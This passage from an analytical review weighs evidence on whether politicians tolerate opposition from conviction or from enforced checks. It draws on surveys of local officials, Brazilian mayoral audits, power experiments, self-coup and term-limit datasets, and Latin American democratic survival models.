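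People with strong political convictions can thus be weakly committed to pluralism. Fearon's point that fear of the opposition can outweigh a sincere belief in fair elections would explain this pattern. The pattern also gives less reason to trust voters and parties to select leaders who tolerate opposition. Bram describes research suggesting that moderates increasingly stay out of American politics because the career has become less attractive to them. If so, the people who reach office are disproportionately those whose tolerance depends most on who is winning.

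Close competition may have a similar effect. Bram measured competition by how evenly each official's county had split between Trump and Biden in 2020. In the most competitive counties, officials were about 19 points more supportive when their own party would gain, while in the least competitive ones, who would gain made hardly any difference. The contrast was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.124), and a county's presidential vote is a poor guide to who wins its local elections.

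Still, the result conflicts with the models in which close elections restrain an incumbent, perhaps because Bram's respondents faced no penalty for cheating. Close elections may increase both politicians' desire for an unfair advantage and the danger of taking one, but a questionnaire measures only the desire.

Officials who expected their opponents to support unfair rules also responded more to their own party's advantage. Unlike Druckman and colleagues, Bram didn't vary this expectation experimentally, and he measured it after respondents had seen the proposals. Some may have endorsed an unfair rule and then told themselves that the other side would do the same.

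### Banning the other party

Reasonable people disagree about how to draw districts, so Bram's second kind of experiment included a law that nobody can defend as fair, a ban on all of the opposing party's candidates for any office in the state. In early 2024 he asked 502 local officials to choose between pairs of imaginary futures. Each future combined a presidential and congressional result, a local election result, a new election law in the respondent's state and a change in the respondent's salary. The laws ranged from a non-binding cap on campaign volunteers, which was meant to be harmless, to the ban on candidates. Bram randomized these features and calculated how much each one changed the chance that a respondent would pick a future.

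A total ban lowered that chance by 20 points compared with the harmless law. If the official's own party won the presidency and Congress, the chance rose by about 57 points compared with losing both. The officials hardly cared about their salaries, perhaps because many earn little from office.

Bram infers from these numbers that partisan victory mattered more to the officials than fair competition did. When he ran the same experiment on the public, victory added 34 points and the total ban subtracted only 8. Banning some opponents had no significant effect on the public's choices. The officials cared more than the public about winning, but they also objected more to the total ban. The ban's effect was about a third as large as victory's among officials and about a quarter as large among the public. By this measure the politicians look slightly more principled than their voters, which supports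 democratic elitism more than Bram's summary suggests.

In 119 cases, a scenario combined the total ban with complete national victory for the respondent's party. Officials picked it 65 per cent of the time. Across all the election laws, they picked scenarios with complete victory about 75 per cent of the time, so the ban lowered the rate by roughly ten points. The alternative scenario usually contained an undemocratic law too, since only one of the five laws was harmless.

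The victory and the ban were also separate features of each scenario, so an official who chose a scenario with both was accepting the ban but wasn't necessarily willing to win by means of it. Some officials may have assumed that a court would strike the ban down within weeks. If so, their choice would show how enforcement can weaken conviction, because an outrageous law is easier to tolerate if somebody else will stop it.

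These are all hypothetical choices by people with limited power. The typical official in Bram's first survey served a community of about 6,000 people. A president can gain far more from silencing opponents, can do far more damage and may face prison if the attempt fails. That politicians would tilt the rules even for an imaginary advantage suggests that many have only a modest aversion to doing so. The studies don't show how many would give in to a large temptation, or how the few who become national leaders differ from the rest.

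### Judging a colleague

Politicians also decide whether to promote colleagues who want to break the rules. That makes them part of the horizontal checks on a future leader, and their motives for enforcing the rules matter as much as the leader's motives for obeying them. *Pre-analysis plan for “Elite Commitments to Democracy”* (Bakke, Dahlum and colleagues, 2024), from a team at the University of Oslo, sets out a way to separate those motives in Norway, a stable democracy where most people assume politicians are loyal to democracy.

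Their model describes a politician deciding whether to support a colleague who has made an undemocratic statement. In slightly simplified notation, the politician adds up

*v* + *p* + (*λ* × *ω* × *r*) + *c* + *ε*

and refuses to support the colleague if the total is zero or more. The first term, *v*, is the politician's own commitment to democratic principles, much like the *v* in the worked example, except that here it can be negative. The pressure from party leaders is *p*, which is negative if they reward people for backing the colleague. Pressure from voters is *c*, and *ε* covers everything else.

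The product in brackets represents pressure from other party members. It depends on how much the politician cares about being seen as a principled democrat (*λ*), how much the party rewards that reputation (*ω*), and how likely other members are to see him that way, given his choice (*r*). If many other members already support the undemocratic colleague, joining them damages his reputation less.

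Suppose, with invented numbers, that one politician has a *v* of 3 and another a *v* of 1. If the other terms add up to 1, both refuse to support the colleague and look equally principled. Then the party leader endorses the colleague, which makes *p* −2.5. The totals are now 1.5 and −0.5, so the first politician still refuses and the second supports the colleague.

Bakke and colleagues planned to vary these pressures at random. Each respondent would choose between two imaginary party members seeking an important post. Some candidates had recently said that the government should be able to censor media that were too critical, or that it should ignore parliament if parliament got in its way. Others had said that a government may bend electoral rules in its favour if its opponents have done so before, which is the reasoning of the grim trigger strategy. For comparison, some had only called for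 better coordination between public authorities. Candidates also differed in their support from party leaders, ordinary members and voters.

Politicians who reject the would-be censor even when leaders, colleagues and voters all like him probably act from conviction, but if they reject him only when the leadership is lukewarm about him, their gatekeeping is mostly enforced. This inference is uncertain because a politician may treat an endorsement as evidence that the candidate is competent. Bakke and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether respondents think the candidate's supporters approve of his undemocratic views.

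The plan also included a test of whether holding office changes people, by comparing candidates who narrowly won a seat with candidates who narrowly lost. The two groups should be similar in background and ambition, so if the winners were more committed to democracy, their experience in office would be a likely cause. Sullivan and colleagues had no such comparison when they attributed much of legislators' tolerance to political experience. Bakke and colleagues didn't predict whether holding office would strengthen or weaken politicians' commitment to democracy. They thought that politicians might absorb democratic norms at work, or might become more calculating about their careers.

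The team later surveyed Norway's elected representatives and party officials, and *Elites as Democratic Gatekeepers* (Goldstein, Bakke and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those of citizens. The team invited about 8,000 people to take part. It also tested whether politicians would accept an undemocratic party as a coalition partner. The abstract describes these experiments but does not report how often politicians rejected undemocratic colleagues or parties. If they usually did so even when the leadership endorsed the colleague or party, that would be better evidence of conviction than anything in the American surveys, because it would show politicians resisting their own side. The choices are still hypothetical, but Norwegian parties do fill posts like those in the experiments, and the original sampling plan covered members of parliament and ministers as well as local councillors.

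### Staged democrats

A politician might reject the would-be censor only because he assumes that everyone else would. That would make him a staged democrat in Valentim's sense, someone who hides his real view of the act in public. Bram's experiments detect hypocrites, who judge the same act differently depending on which party commits it. Varying which party gains won't expose a staged democrat, because his view of the act is the same either way.

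Valentim compared telephone surveys with the actual results of 329 Swiss referendums between 1981 and 2019. Positions that no far-right party backed did about 1.7 percentage points better in the vote than in the surveys. For positions that a far-right party backed, the gap was about 4.5 points larger. This difference could arise because people hid their opinions or because supporters of those positions were less willing to take part in surveys.

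He then examined how parties responded. For each party, he averaged the gap between the official vote for its referendum positions and the support declared in surveys over the four years before an election, and compared that average with the party's next manifesto. The data cover 16 parties and ten elections. When far-right parties' positions had more hidden support, their next manifestos contained fewer positive references to minorities. Other parties did not react this way. The result held when Valentim replaced the gap with the vote share alone, so biased surveys probably don't explain the parties' behaviour, but this check can't show whether citizens had been hiding their views.

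The parties may have responded this way because their politicians had held harsher views all along and voiced them once voters seemed receptive, in which case their earlier moderation was insincere. Or the politicians may have had no strong view and taken whatever position would win votes. Valentim's data don't show which explanation is right. A party can also publish a manifesto hostile to minorities without trying to shut down the opposition.

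Valentim studied hidden opinions among citizens and the reactions of parties, so applying his idea to presidents and prime ministers is an inference. A leader who only pretended to be a democrat would behave like a sincere one for as long as he thought intolerance would disgrace him. If he learned that his supporters minded it less than he had feared, he could abandon his restraint without any change in the courts, the constitution or the opposition's strength. He could learn this from private polling or from an abuse of power that nobody punished.

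## What people in power do when a check is removed

Politicians gain nothing by endorsing an unfair rule on a questionnaire, but a mayor can gain by stealing from a real budget, so researchers have also studied officials who handle public money under different checks. They mainly use natural experiments, in which a rule or accident removes a check from one group but not from a similar group. If the first group then behaves worse, the check was probably restraining it.

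The best evidence is about the theft of money in Brazilian towns. Theft is very different from jailing opponents, but it leaves records that auditors can examine.

### Mayors who cannot run again

A constitutional change in 1997 let Brazilian mayors seek a second consecutive term but not a third, so only first-term mayors have re-election as a reason to keep voters happy. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to each for about a week. The auditors found many kinds of fraud. In Itapetinga, for example, officials posted calls for bids to supply school lunches one hour before the deadline, and the only firm that bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

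*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) used reports from the first eleven lotteries to estimate how much of the audited money involved rigged purchasing, diversion or inflated invoices. The share was 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors and about 5.5 per cent under first-term mayors, which Ferraz and Finan report as 27 per cent lower.

They explain it with a simple model. Some mayors are honest in any circumstances, and the rest are corrupt but able to pretend. In each term, a corrupt mayor gets a chance to take some amount *r*. If he takes it in his first term, voters notice that they are worse off and remove him. He therefore behaves honestly in that term if

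*r* ≤ *δ*(*μ* + *E*)

Here *μ* is the average amount he could take in a second term, *E* is his enjoyment of office, and *δ* is a number below one that discounts the future. If *μ* is 10, *E* is 5 and *δ* is 0.8, he passes up anything worth 12 or less in his first term. In his second term he takes whatever he can get. Until then, voters can't tell him from an honest mayor, much as they can't identify the closet autocrat in the model by Chiopris and colleagues.

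A lottery determined which towns were audited, but not which mayors were in their second term. Second-term mayors have won twice, so they may be better politicians, and political skill may help them steal. They have also had more time to learn how to steal and whom to trust. To test these rival explanations, Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with several groups of first-term mayors.

| First-term mayors in the comparison | What it holds roughly equal | How much less they misappropriated (percentage points of audited money) |
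|---|---|---|
| All | Measured features of mayor and town | 2.7 |
| Those who beat an incumbent in 2000, adjusting for the margin | Type of town | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| Those who later won re-election | Political skill | 4.0 |
| Those who had been mayor before | Experience | 3.9 |
| Those who had been mayor or a local legislator before | Experience | 2.9 |

Every estimate shows a gap, but some are shaky. The close-election figures are only weakly significant. The 4.0 figure is probably too high, because some corrupt first-term mayors had already lost re-election after the audits exposed them, and those who survived were unusually honest. Correcting for this lowered the figure to 3.4. Selection can also make the effect look smaller than it is, because voters remove some corrupt mayors after one term, which should, if anything, leave second-term mayors more honest than average.

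Second-term mayors who ran for higher office in 2006 had misappropriated 4.9 points less than other second-term mayors. They had just as much experience but still needed votes. Mayors with clean audits may also have been more willing to run, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

In municipalities without a judicial district, second-term mayors misappropriated about 4.9 points more than first-term mayors, compared with about 1.2 points more in municipalities with one. The gap was smaller mostly because second-term mayors stole less in places with a judicial district. The courts seem to have partly replaced voters as a check, although municipalities with courts may differ in other ways.

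The gap also disappeared where the mayor's party held slightly more than half the council. Ferraz and Finan suggest that first-term mayors in such towns feel free to steal because they are almost sure of re-election. Their estimates don't fit this explanation well, since it was mainly the second-term mayors who stole less where their party was strong.

### The same test on more audits

In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) repeated the test on 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. The reports run to about 185,000 pages, so the researchers used GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to extract the sums of money and count the cases. Its estimates of the corrupt share of the money correlated with earlier hand-coded estimates at 0.44 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The hand-coded estimates correlated with one another only somewhat better, at 0.48 to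 0.71.

The effect was in the same direction but smaller. First-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to have any corruption in their reports, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of cases or in the share of money involved. The original 27 per cent estimate was for that share, and the new estimate is small enough to reject it. A version of the test based on close elections also found no significant effect, but it was too imprecise to contradict the main results.

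The machine coding is probably not the main reason for the difference. Dahis and colleagues reproduced the original finding when they used only the 2003 and 2004 audits. The gap between first-term and second-term mayors was close to zero from 2005 to 2012 and reappeared from 2013 to 2015. Hand-coded data through 2009 also show the gap fading after 2004.

The threat of prosecution may explain much of this pattern. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell again for mayors elected in 2012. If all mayors feared prosecution, no longer facing re-election would have made less difference to them. Dahis and colleagues also found some evidence that the Workers' Party, which grew quickly after winning the presidency in 2002, brought in less honest first-term mayors. The 27 per cent figure therefore comes from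 a period when the other checks on Brazilian mayors were fairly weak, and it would be a mistake to expect the same figure elsewhere.

### Fear of prosecution

The lottery picked some towns more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compares towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. This comparison is much less open to bias than the one between first-term and second-term mayors, because the lottery decided which towns were in which group.

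Auditors found about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption in towns that had been audited before than in towns that had not. The mayors of the previously audited towns behaved better even though both groups had the same chance of selection in the new lottery. They had probably come to see corruption as riskier. Mayors could also learn from their neighbours. In towns with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbouring town reduced corruption by about 7.5 per cent. There was no such effect in towns without local media.

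An audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a conviction by 20 per cent, from a base of under 3 per cent a year. To find out whether mayors feared voters or the law, Avis and colleagues studied those who went through two audits affecting the same term. Corruption fell by about 13 per cent in this group, and at least as much among second-term mayors, although the numbers were too small for a firm comparison. In a statistical model of the mayors' choices, 94 per cent of the overall reduction came from consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution and a ruined reputation.

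Second-term mayors no longer faced re-election, but the police could still investigate them, so at least some of their remaining honesty was also enforced. When a study removes only one check, attributing all the remaining good behaviour to conviction overestimates conviction.

### A sudden gain in money

A leader can also gain power while every formal check stays in place. The closest match in the Brazilian evidence is a jump in a town's budget. Federal transfers to municipalities rise in steps at fixed population thresholds, starting at 10,189 inhabitants, so a town just above a threshold is entitled to noticeably more money than a similar town just below it.

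Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, used these steps to study 1,202 audits. They found that a 10 per cent increase in transfers raised the share of mayors with any violation by 4.7 percentage points, and the share with a severe violation, such as fraud or favouring a particular firm, by 7.3 points. The same increase made incumbents about 4 points more likely to win re-election.

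Voters kept mayors who were stealing more. Brollo and colleagues explain that a mayor with a bigger budget can steal more and still provide the services voters expect, so theft becomes harder to notice. Voters did punish exposed corruption less in towns just above a threshold. Larger transfers also reduced the share of challengers with a college degree, which suggests that incumbents faced weaker opponents.

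So the extra money increased the temptation to steal and weakened the check at the same time. A national leader who receives emergency powers might be in a similar position. But the windfall need not have changed the mayors' scruples, because even a mayor whose scruples stayed the same would steal more if there were more to take and less chance of losing office over it.

### Power in the laboratory

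Laboratory experiments can test more directly whether power itself changes people. The psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003 that people with power act more freely on their impulses because they have less to fear from others. Those impulses could be generous as well as greedy. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review that cites their work, suggests that a person's traits may determine whether power has good or bad effects.

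Many early experiments asked people to imagine having power or to remember a time when they had it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues object that participants can guess what the researchers expect and that little depends on their choices. They instead gave Swiss business students control over other students' pay. Each leader could keep the default split, share more equally, or take an extra 50 points, which made the followers lose 60. Leaders acted anonymously, and nobody could punish them.

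Leaders with one follower and these three options had a 39 per cent chance of choosing the selfish split. For leaders with three followers, the chance was 61 per cent, and it was 78 per cent when these leaders also had a fourth option, which let them take an extra 150 points at a cost of 180.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the selfish split. The leaders then made fifteen decisions. Some received two more followers after the fifth decision and the more lucrative option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish split, 19 per cent of those given this extra power never made a selfish choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 47 per cent of those without it. Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at the start, but honesty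 did not protect them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but leaders whose scruples never changed could have produced much the same results. Extra followers alone raised the estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds only from 20 to 25 per cent, which just missed statistical significance. Adding a more lucrative option raised it to 39 per cent. Many leaders may have been willing all along to act selfishly for that larger payoff. With three followers, the same selfish choice also took 20 points from each instead of 60 from one, which some leaders may have found easier to justify.

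Later research partly supports this. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) also varied how many followers and options leaders had. They found that leaders with more followers reasoned less from moral principles, but had only suggestive evidence that this made the leaders more selfish.

Studies disagree about whether good character protects people from being corrupted by power. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) combines a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. It links feeling powerful to less selfishness in people with a strong moral identity, meaning that they see being moral as central to who they are, and to more selfishness in people with a weak one. Bendahan and colleagues found no such protection when they measured honesty, a different trait, and gave people actual control over money. Lacking power may also have bad effects,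 since *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* connects lower power with more lying for self-promotion. The experiments give fairly good evidence that people with more power over others' money take more of it, but weaker evidence that power changes their character.

### Officials who behaved well anyway

Many officials stayed honest, or at least left no trace of dishonesty. Auditors found no corruption in 22 per cent of the municipalities that Ferraz and Finan studied, and Brollo and colleagues found no severe violations by 54 per cent of mayors. Both figures combine first-term and second-term mayors, but even under second-term mayors, Ferraz and Finan found no sign of corruption in more than nine-tenths of the audited money.

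Estimates of the mayors' corruption vary widely. Dahis and colleagues put the corrupt share of the money at roughly 2 to 3 per cent, while Avis and colleagues, using a random sample of reports, put it at 30 per cent. All the mayors could still go to prison, so at least one check on them remained.

The students had nothing like that to fear, so the 19 per cent who never made a selfish choice after gaining extra power are better evidence of conviction than honest mayors are. They gave up real money, although leaders in that experiment earned only about $59 on average.

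### From theft to intolerance

None of these studies measured how officials treated their opponents. Theft and repression both use public office for the holder's benefit, at the expense of people who can't easily resist, so a mayor who stops stealing only when he fears the police might also leave a hostile newspaper alone only when he fears the courts. But a thief usually knows that he is stealing, whereas a leader who bans a party may believe he is saving the country. Some leaders who would never take a bribe might therefore jail their critics with a clear conscience. Bram's finding that strong ideologues responded most to their own party's advantage gives some support to this idea.

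Removing the prospect of re-election could increase theft but reduce intolerance. A mayor who can't run again has less reason to behave honestly than a first-term mayor, but he also has less reason to harass his rivals, because he won't face them at the next election. This would not apply to a leader who badly wants his party to win, or to one who plans to evade the term limit, as some presidents have done.

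Brazil's mayors also had no control over the federal auditors and prosecutors who investigated them, whereas a national leader may be able to appoint or dismiss such officials.

Theft can make a leader less tolerant of opposition. A leader who has stolen risks prison once his opponents take office and examine the records, so he has a strong reason to keep them out. The threat of prosecution made Brazilian mayors steal less, but it also makes losing an election more dangerous for a leader who has already stolen a great deal.

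## Cross-national data on power grabs and what predicts them

A president who wants to silence his critics may be able to dissolve the national congress and rewrite the constitution, which a Brazilian mayor can't do. Several researchers have compiled lists of national leaders who tried something of the kind, but their totals range from 46 to 495, and the lists include little information about leaders who never tried.

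### Counting power grabs

In an Asia Times article published shortly after South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who maintain a dataset of coups, counted only self-coups attempted by democratically elected leaders. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) also includes attempts by dictators. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) covers only leaders' unconstitutional attempts to stay beyond their constitutional term. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) uses the broadest definition, which covers gradual as well as sudden expansions of power.

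| Dataset | Period | Leaders covered | What counts | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | Democratically elected | Illegal moves against other institutions or elections | 46 |
| Zhu | 1945–2023 | All | Unconstitutional extensions of the leader's own term | 83 |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | All | Sudden, illegal moves to keep or extend power | 147 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | All | Sudden and gradual expansions of power | 495 |

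Most of the difference between the counts of 46 and 147 comes from power grabs by dictators. A Wikipedia article reproduced in GlyphSignal's *Self-coup* estimates that there were 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and early 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Baturo and Tolstrup count 495 events by 279 leaders. Their total is higher because they go back to 1918, include gradual takeovers like Viktor Orbán's in Hungary, and count some leaders more than once.

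Even researchers who study only self-coups disagree about where and when they have happened, as Goldsmith found when he drew on eight earlier datasets. He counted a move as a self-coup only if it was sudden and illegal and the leader was directly involved. Ninety other incidents came close but did not fully meet these criteria.

Self-coup data include only illegal power grabs, so they omit some of the leaders who faced the weakest checks. If a president controls the judges, they can make his power grab legal. In 2017 Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, got approval from the courts to run again despite a term limit, and Chin and Wright leave him out because the procedure was constitutional.

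About 15 of the 46 attempts Chin and Wright count took place in the past decade. Bermeo had found only one self-coup in a democracy between 2000 and 2013 and thought the method was dying out. Self-coups may have become more common since then, or Chin and Wright may be using a wider definition. They include Donald Trump's pressure on officials after the 2020 election, for instance, and around 40 per cent of their cases are attempts to undermine an election or keep the winner from taking office.

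Chin and Wright suggest that self-coups have become more common partly because democracies are less willing to punish coup leaders by withholding recognition, aid or trade, though they say this needs more research. If they are right, fear of foreign punishment explains some of the earlier restraint. They also blame the rise of politics centred on individual leaders. Goldsmith found that after a self-coup, more international aid tends to go with a lower chance of competitive elections, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors routinely use aid to make such leaders restore democracy.

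### How many leaders could have tried?

We can't tell from a list of attempts how tempted leaders are in general. We would also need to know how many elected leaders had the opportunity, and they are hard to identify because a president could attempt a self-coup on any day in office.

Years of democratic government can serve as a crude substitute. According to a summary reposted in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*, the world had 87 democracies at the end of 2025. If the number was similar throughout the past decade, the 15 or so attempts Chin and Wright count work out at about one for every 60 years of democratic government. This estimate is rough because the two sources may define democracy differently. There were far fewer democracies for much of the period since 1945, so part of the long-run increase in self-coups may reflect the larger number of elected leaders who could attempt one.

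Term limits allow a better calculation, because they set a date on which a president must either leave or find a way to stay. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, identified 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit, 46 of them by leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections.

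Versteeg and colleagues report that about a third of the leaders who reached the end of their term tried to stay, or about half if the world's strongest democracies are excluded. The 60 attempts equal only about a quarter of the 234 presidents, perhaps because some presidents left office before term limits could affect them. Six of the attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president, not the incumbent.

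Either fraction is far higher than the yearly rate of self-coups. A president at his term limit must choose between obeying the rules and keeping power, a choice he could put off in his first term. Term limits are therefore one of the few regular tests of restraint that many leaders face. They test only one kind of restraint, though, since a president who leaves on time may still have harassed journalists while in office.

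Either conviction or checks could explain the difference between strong and weak democracies. Strong democracies may elect leaders who would never consider staying in office past their terms, or their courts, parties and voters may make any attempt to do so hopeless.

None of the 60 attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright. Forty relied on amending it, and about 60 per cent of those succeeded. All five presidents who adopted a new constitution and claimed that it restarted the count of their terms succeeded, as did all three who delayed elections. Attempts to have courts reinterpret the term limit succeeded in five cases out of six. Installing a loyal successor was much riskier, failing in four cases out of six.

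Even China's government, which routinely violates its constitution's free-speech clause, amended the constitution in 2018 to remove the presidential term limit. Versteeg and colleagues explain that overstaying is unusually easy to notice because anybody can count a president's years in office. This fits Fearon's argument that citizens can coordinate against a ruler when they all learn of a violation at once. Presidents who look for a legal way to stay seem to worry about the consequences of staying illegally.

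Courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful evasions. Colombia's was the only court to stop an attempt, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe's plan to run for a third term. Popular resistance defeated most of the failed amendments.

### Why so many attempts succeed

More than four-fifths of the self-coups that Chin and Wright count succeeded, which leaves at most nine failures. Zhu counts 64 successes in 83 attempts, or 77 per cent. Attempts to evade term limits succeeded 67 per cent of the time. These percentages cover only leaders who decided to try, so they don't show that checks on leaders hardly work.

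Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay past his term limit but never tried because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues don't count this as an attempt, so it isn't among their recorded failures, even though Ghana's checks may have worked as well as checks can by deterring him. They do count the campaign of Zambia's president, Frederick Chiluba, as a failure, because it had already produced a bill and a public fight when he withdrew his support a day before the bill was due in parliament. If he had given up a few months earlier, they might not have counted his case either.

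The worked example with a leader and a restrainer shows how large this distortion could be. A leader with no scruples in that example attempts a power grab only if *q*, the chance that opposition succeeds, is below one third. Nobody opposes him if *q* is below 0.2.

Now suppose that every leader lacks scruples and that *q* varies evenly from 0 to 1 across countries. A third of the leaders would attempt a power grab, and about 89 per cent of those attempts would succeed. If all the leaders tried, only 52 per cent would succeed. The checks are fairly strong, but a researcher who looked only at actual attempts would conclude that they were weak.

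The other two thirds of the leaders comply purely because they expect to lose. But very different assumptions could produce nearly the same data. Suppose that *q* is 0.1 everywhere, so nobody resists, and that two thirds of leaders have a *v* above 10, which is enough to keep them from trying. Again a third would try, but this time all would succeed, and the leaders who comply would do so entirely from conviction. Some real attempts fail, so this second case can't explain all the data, but a mixture of the two would fit the real figures as well as either. The rates of attempts and success therefore can't, by themselves, separate internalized from enforced pluralism.

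Selection probably doesn't explain all of the high success rate. People who plot ordinary coups presumably wait for a good moment too, yet only half of their attempts succeed. A sitting leader starts with control of the government and often the loyalty of the security forces, so he needs fewer people to change sides. Some leaders also misjudge their chances. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, acted without the apparent support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual.

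Only one leader in Chin and Wright's data, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup, and he had to agree to an early election in which he wouldn't run. A leader who knows this record has good reason not to attempt a self-coup unless he is confident it will succeed.

### Where powerful actors valued democracy

To study conviction, researchers need to measure it separately from whether a leader attempted a power grab. In *Democratic Breakdown and Survival*, Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2013) tried to do this for twenty Latin American countries by identifying which actors had a "normative preference for democracy", meaning that they valued it above any particular policy result and would accept losses to defend it.

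Pérez-Liñán and Mainwaring (2014) explain in *La supervivencia de la democracia en América Latina (1945-2005)* that nineteen research assistants wrote histories of the main political actors under more than 290 administrations between 1944 and 2010. Each administration usually had three to seven such actors, such as the president, the parties, the army, business associations and unions. The assistants coded 1,460 actors in all. The country reports averaged 83 pages and about 50 historical sources.

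Since almost everyone praises democracy, the assistants looked for evidence against commitment. They used ten warning signs, such as claiming to be the people's only representative, rejecting democratic procedures after an unfavourable result, or repeatedly calling peaceful opponents enemies of the country. For governments, the signs also included frequently manipulating the rules for their own advantage and introducing partisan indoctrination in schools. Opposition groups failed the test if, for example, they accepted fraud or violence. An actor scored 1 if it showed none of the ten signs, 0.5 if its case was ambiguous, and 0 if it clearly showed even one.

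The assistants also coded whether actors were radical, which roughly meant having policy goals far from other people's and refusing to bargain or wait. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán then averaged both scores across the actors in each country and year.

They used these averages to predict when democracies and semi-democracies would collapse into authoritarian rule. Between 1945 and 2005 there were 26 such breakdowns in 644 country-years. With the other variables left out, their estimate of the yearly risk *p* is

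log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + 3.05*R* − 3.69*N*

where *R* is roughly the share of powerful actors who were radical and *N* the share who valued democracy for itself. If *N* rises by a tenth, say from 0.5 to 0.6, the odds of a breakdown that year fall by about 31 per cent.

Pérez-Liñán and Mainwaring also calculated the model's predictions for extreme cases, holding a country's other characteristics at their averages. If every actor were radical and none valued democracy, the yearly risk would be about 80 per cent. If they all became moderate, it would fall to 16 per cent, and a typical regime would last about six years. If they all came to value democracy as well, the risk would be 0.5 per cent, and a typical regime would last more than two hundred years.

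These estimates are based on only 26 breakdowns, so the margin of error around the coefficient on *N* is wide. At the 95 per cent level, moving from no committed actors to complete commitment could cut the odds of breakdown by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 800. The evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

Income per head and economic growth, by contrast, had no significant effect on democratic survival, but a more democratic region made breakdown less likely. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán partly credit the spread of democratic ideals, but also mention rules that the Organization of American States adopted to protect elected governments. The regional effect could therefore involve both conviction and enforcement.

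#### Did the coders measure conviction?

The ten warning signs are public statements and actions, so an actor who secretly despised democracy but feared the consequences of showing it, like one of Valentim's staged democrats, could score 1. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán designed the rules to screen out insincere talk, and they argue that some signals, such as conceding an election, are credible because they require a sacrifice. But Nicolás Maduro conceded the legislative election of 2015. He would presumably have failed the test anyway, since one clear warning sign is enough, but a more careful opportunist might have passed.

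Pérez-Liñán and Mainwaring also address a related worry, that their argument is circular because actors who attack democracy score low and democracies under attack tend to collapse. They reply that commitment to democracy and its survival don't always go together, since committed democrats may lose to stronger enemies and people with no attachment to democracy may support it because it suits them. The assistants who coded the actors did not code the type of regime. The scores were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.84 between one period and the next, so they were not changing with every crisis.

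This reply deals with circularity in the definitions better than it deals with hindsight. The assistants worked from histories, and historians who know that a democracy collapsed may pay more attention to how its politicians undermined it. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán acknowledge that a crisis can also drive actors to extremes and then bring the regime down, but they point to cases in which the change of attitude clearly came first.

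Argentina is Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán's main example. Its unions and major parties repeatedly supported coups against elected governments they disliked before 1976, but stopped after the military dictatorship of 1976–83. The unions kept supporting democracy even though average real wages fell by 35 per cent between 1984 and 1992. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán think that self-interest can explain the earlier support for coups but not the later support for democracy. Yet the unions had just lived through a devastating dictatorship and may have concluded that another would hurt them more than falling wages. If so, they supported democracy because they feared another coup, not because they valued democracy for itself.

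López's 2015 review of the book-length version of the research objects that a correlational study gives only limited evidence about causes. He also notes that historians rely heavily on documents from formal organisations, so armies and churches appear as important actors while the poor and the middle classes do not. He is less persuasive when he complains that the case against economic explanations uses actors' preferences as the outcome. The survival estimates in the 2013 and 2014 articles use regime breakdown as the outcome, and income doesn't predict that either.

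A bigger limitation for the question of leaders' motives is that *N* is an average across several actors, and the president is only one of them. Most of the examples that Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán discuss are military coups against elected presidents. Their results suggest that democracies last longer when the people who could overthrow or defend them believe in democracy, but tell us less about what a particular president would do if he could get away with a power grab. Conviction among generals, party leaders and unionists may even act as a check on a president, because people who believe in democracy are more likely to resist him.

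### Presidents who control the other branches

Pérez-Liñán, Nicolás Schmidt and Daniela Vairo (2019) later studied the checks themselves in 18 Latin American countries from 1925 to 2016. They built two indices of presidential hegemony, which they define as the executive's ability to control the legislature and the judiciary, and compared them with how long democracies lasted. They found that hegemony was a major source of instability. Global Americans' *Presidential hegemony and democratic deterioration* summarises the research.

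A president who controls the other branches can use the state to weaken the opposition, and a weaker opposition makes it easier for him to take over the institutions that are still independent. He might call a constituent assembly in which his supporters are overrepresented, or appoint officials to rival elected ones.

Political scientists used to worry more about the opposite situation, in which a president and a hostile legislature block each other until somebody breaks the deadlock by force. More than half of the self-coups in Chin and Wright's data were attacks on the legislature or the judiciary, and a president who already controls both has no need to attack them. It seems likely that strong opposition in other branches sometimes provokes a self-coup, while weak opposition allows a slower takeover that a count of self-coups would miss.

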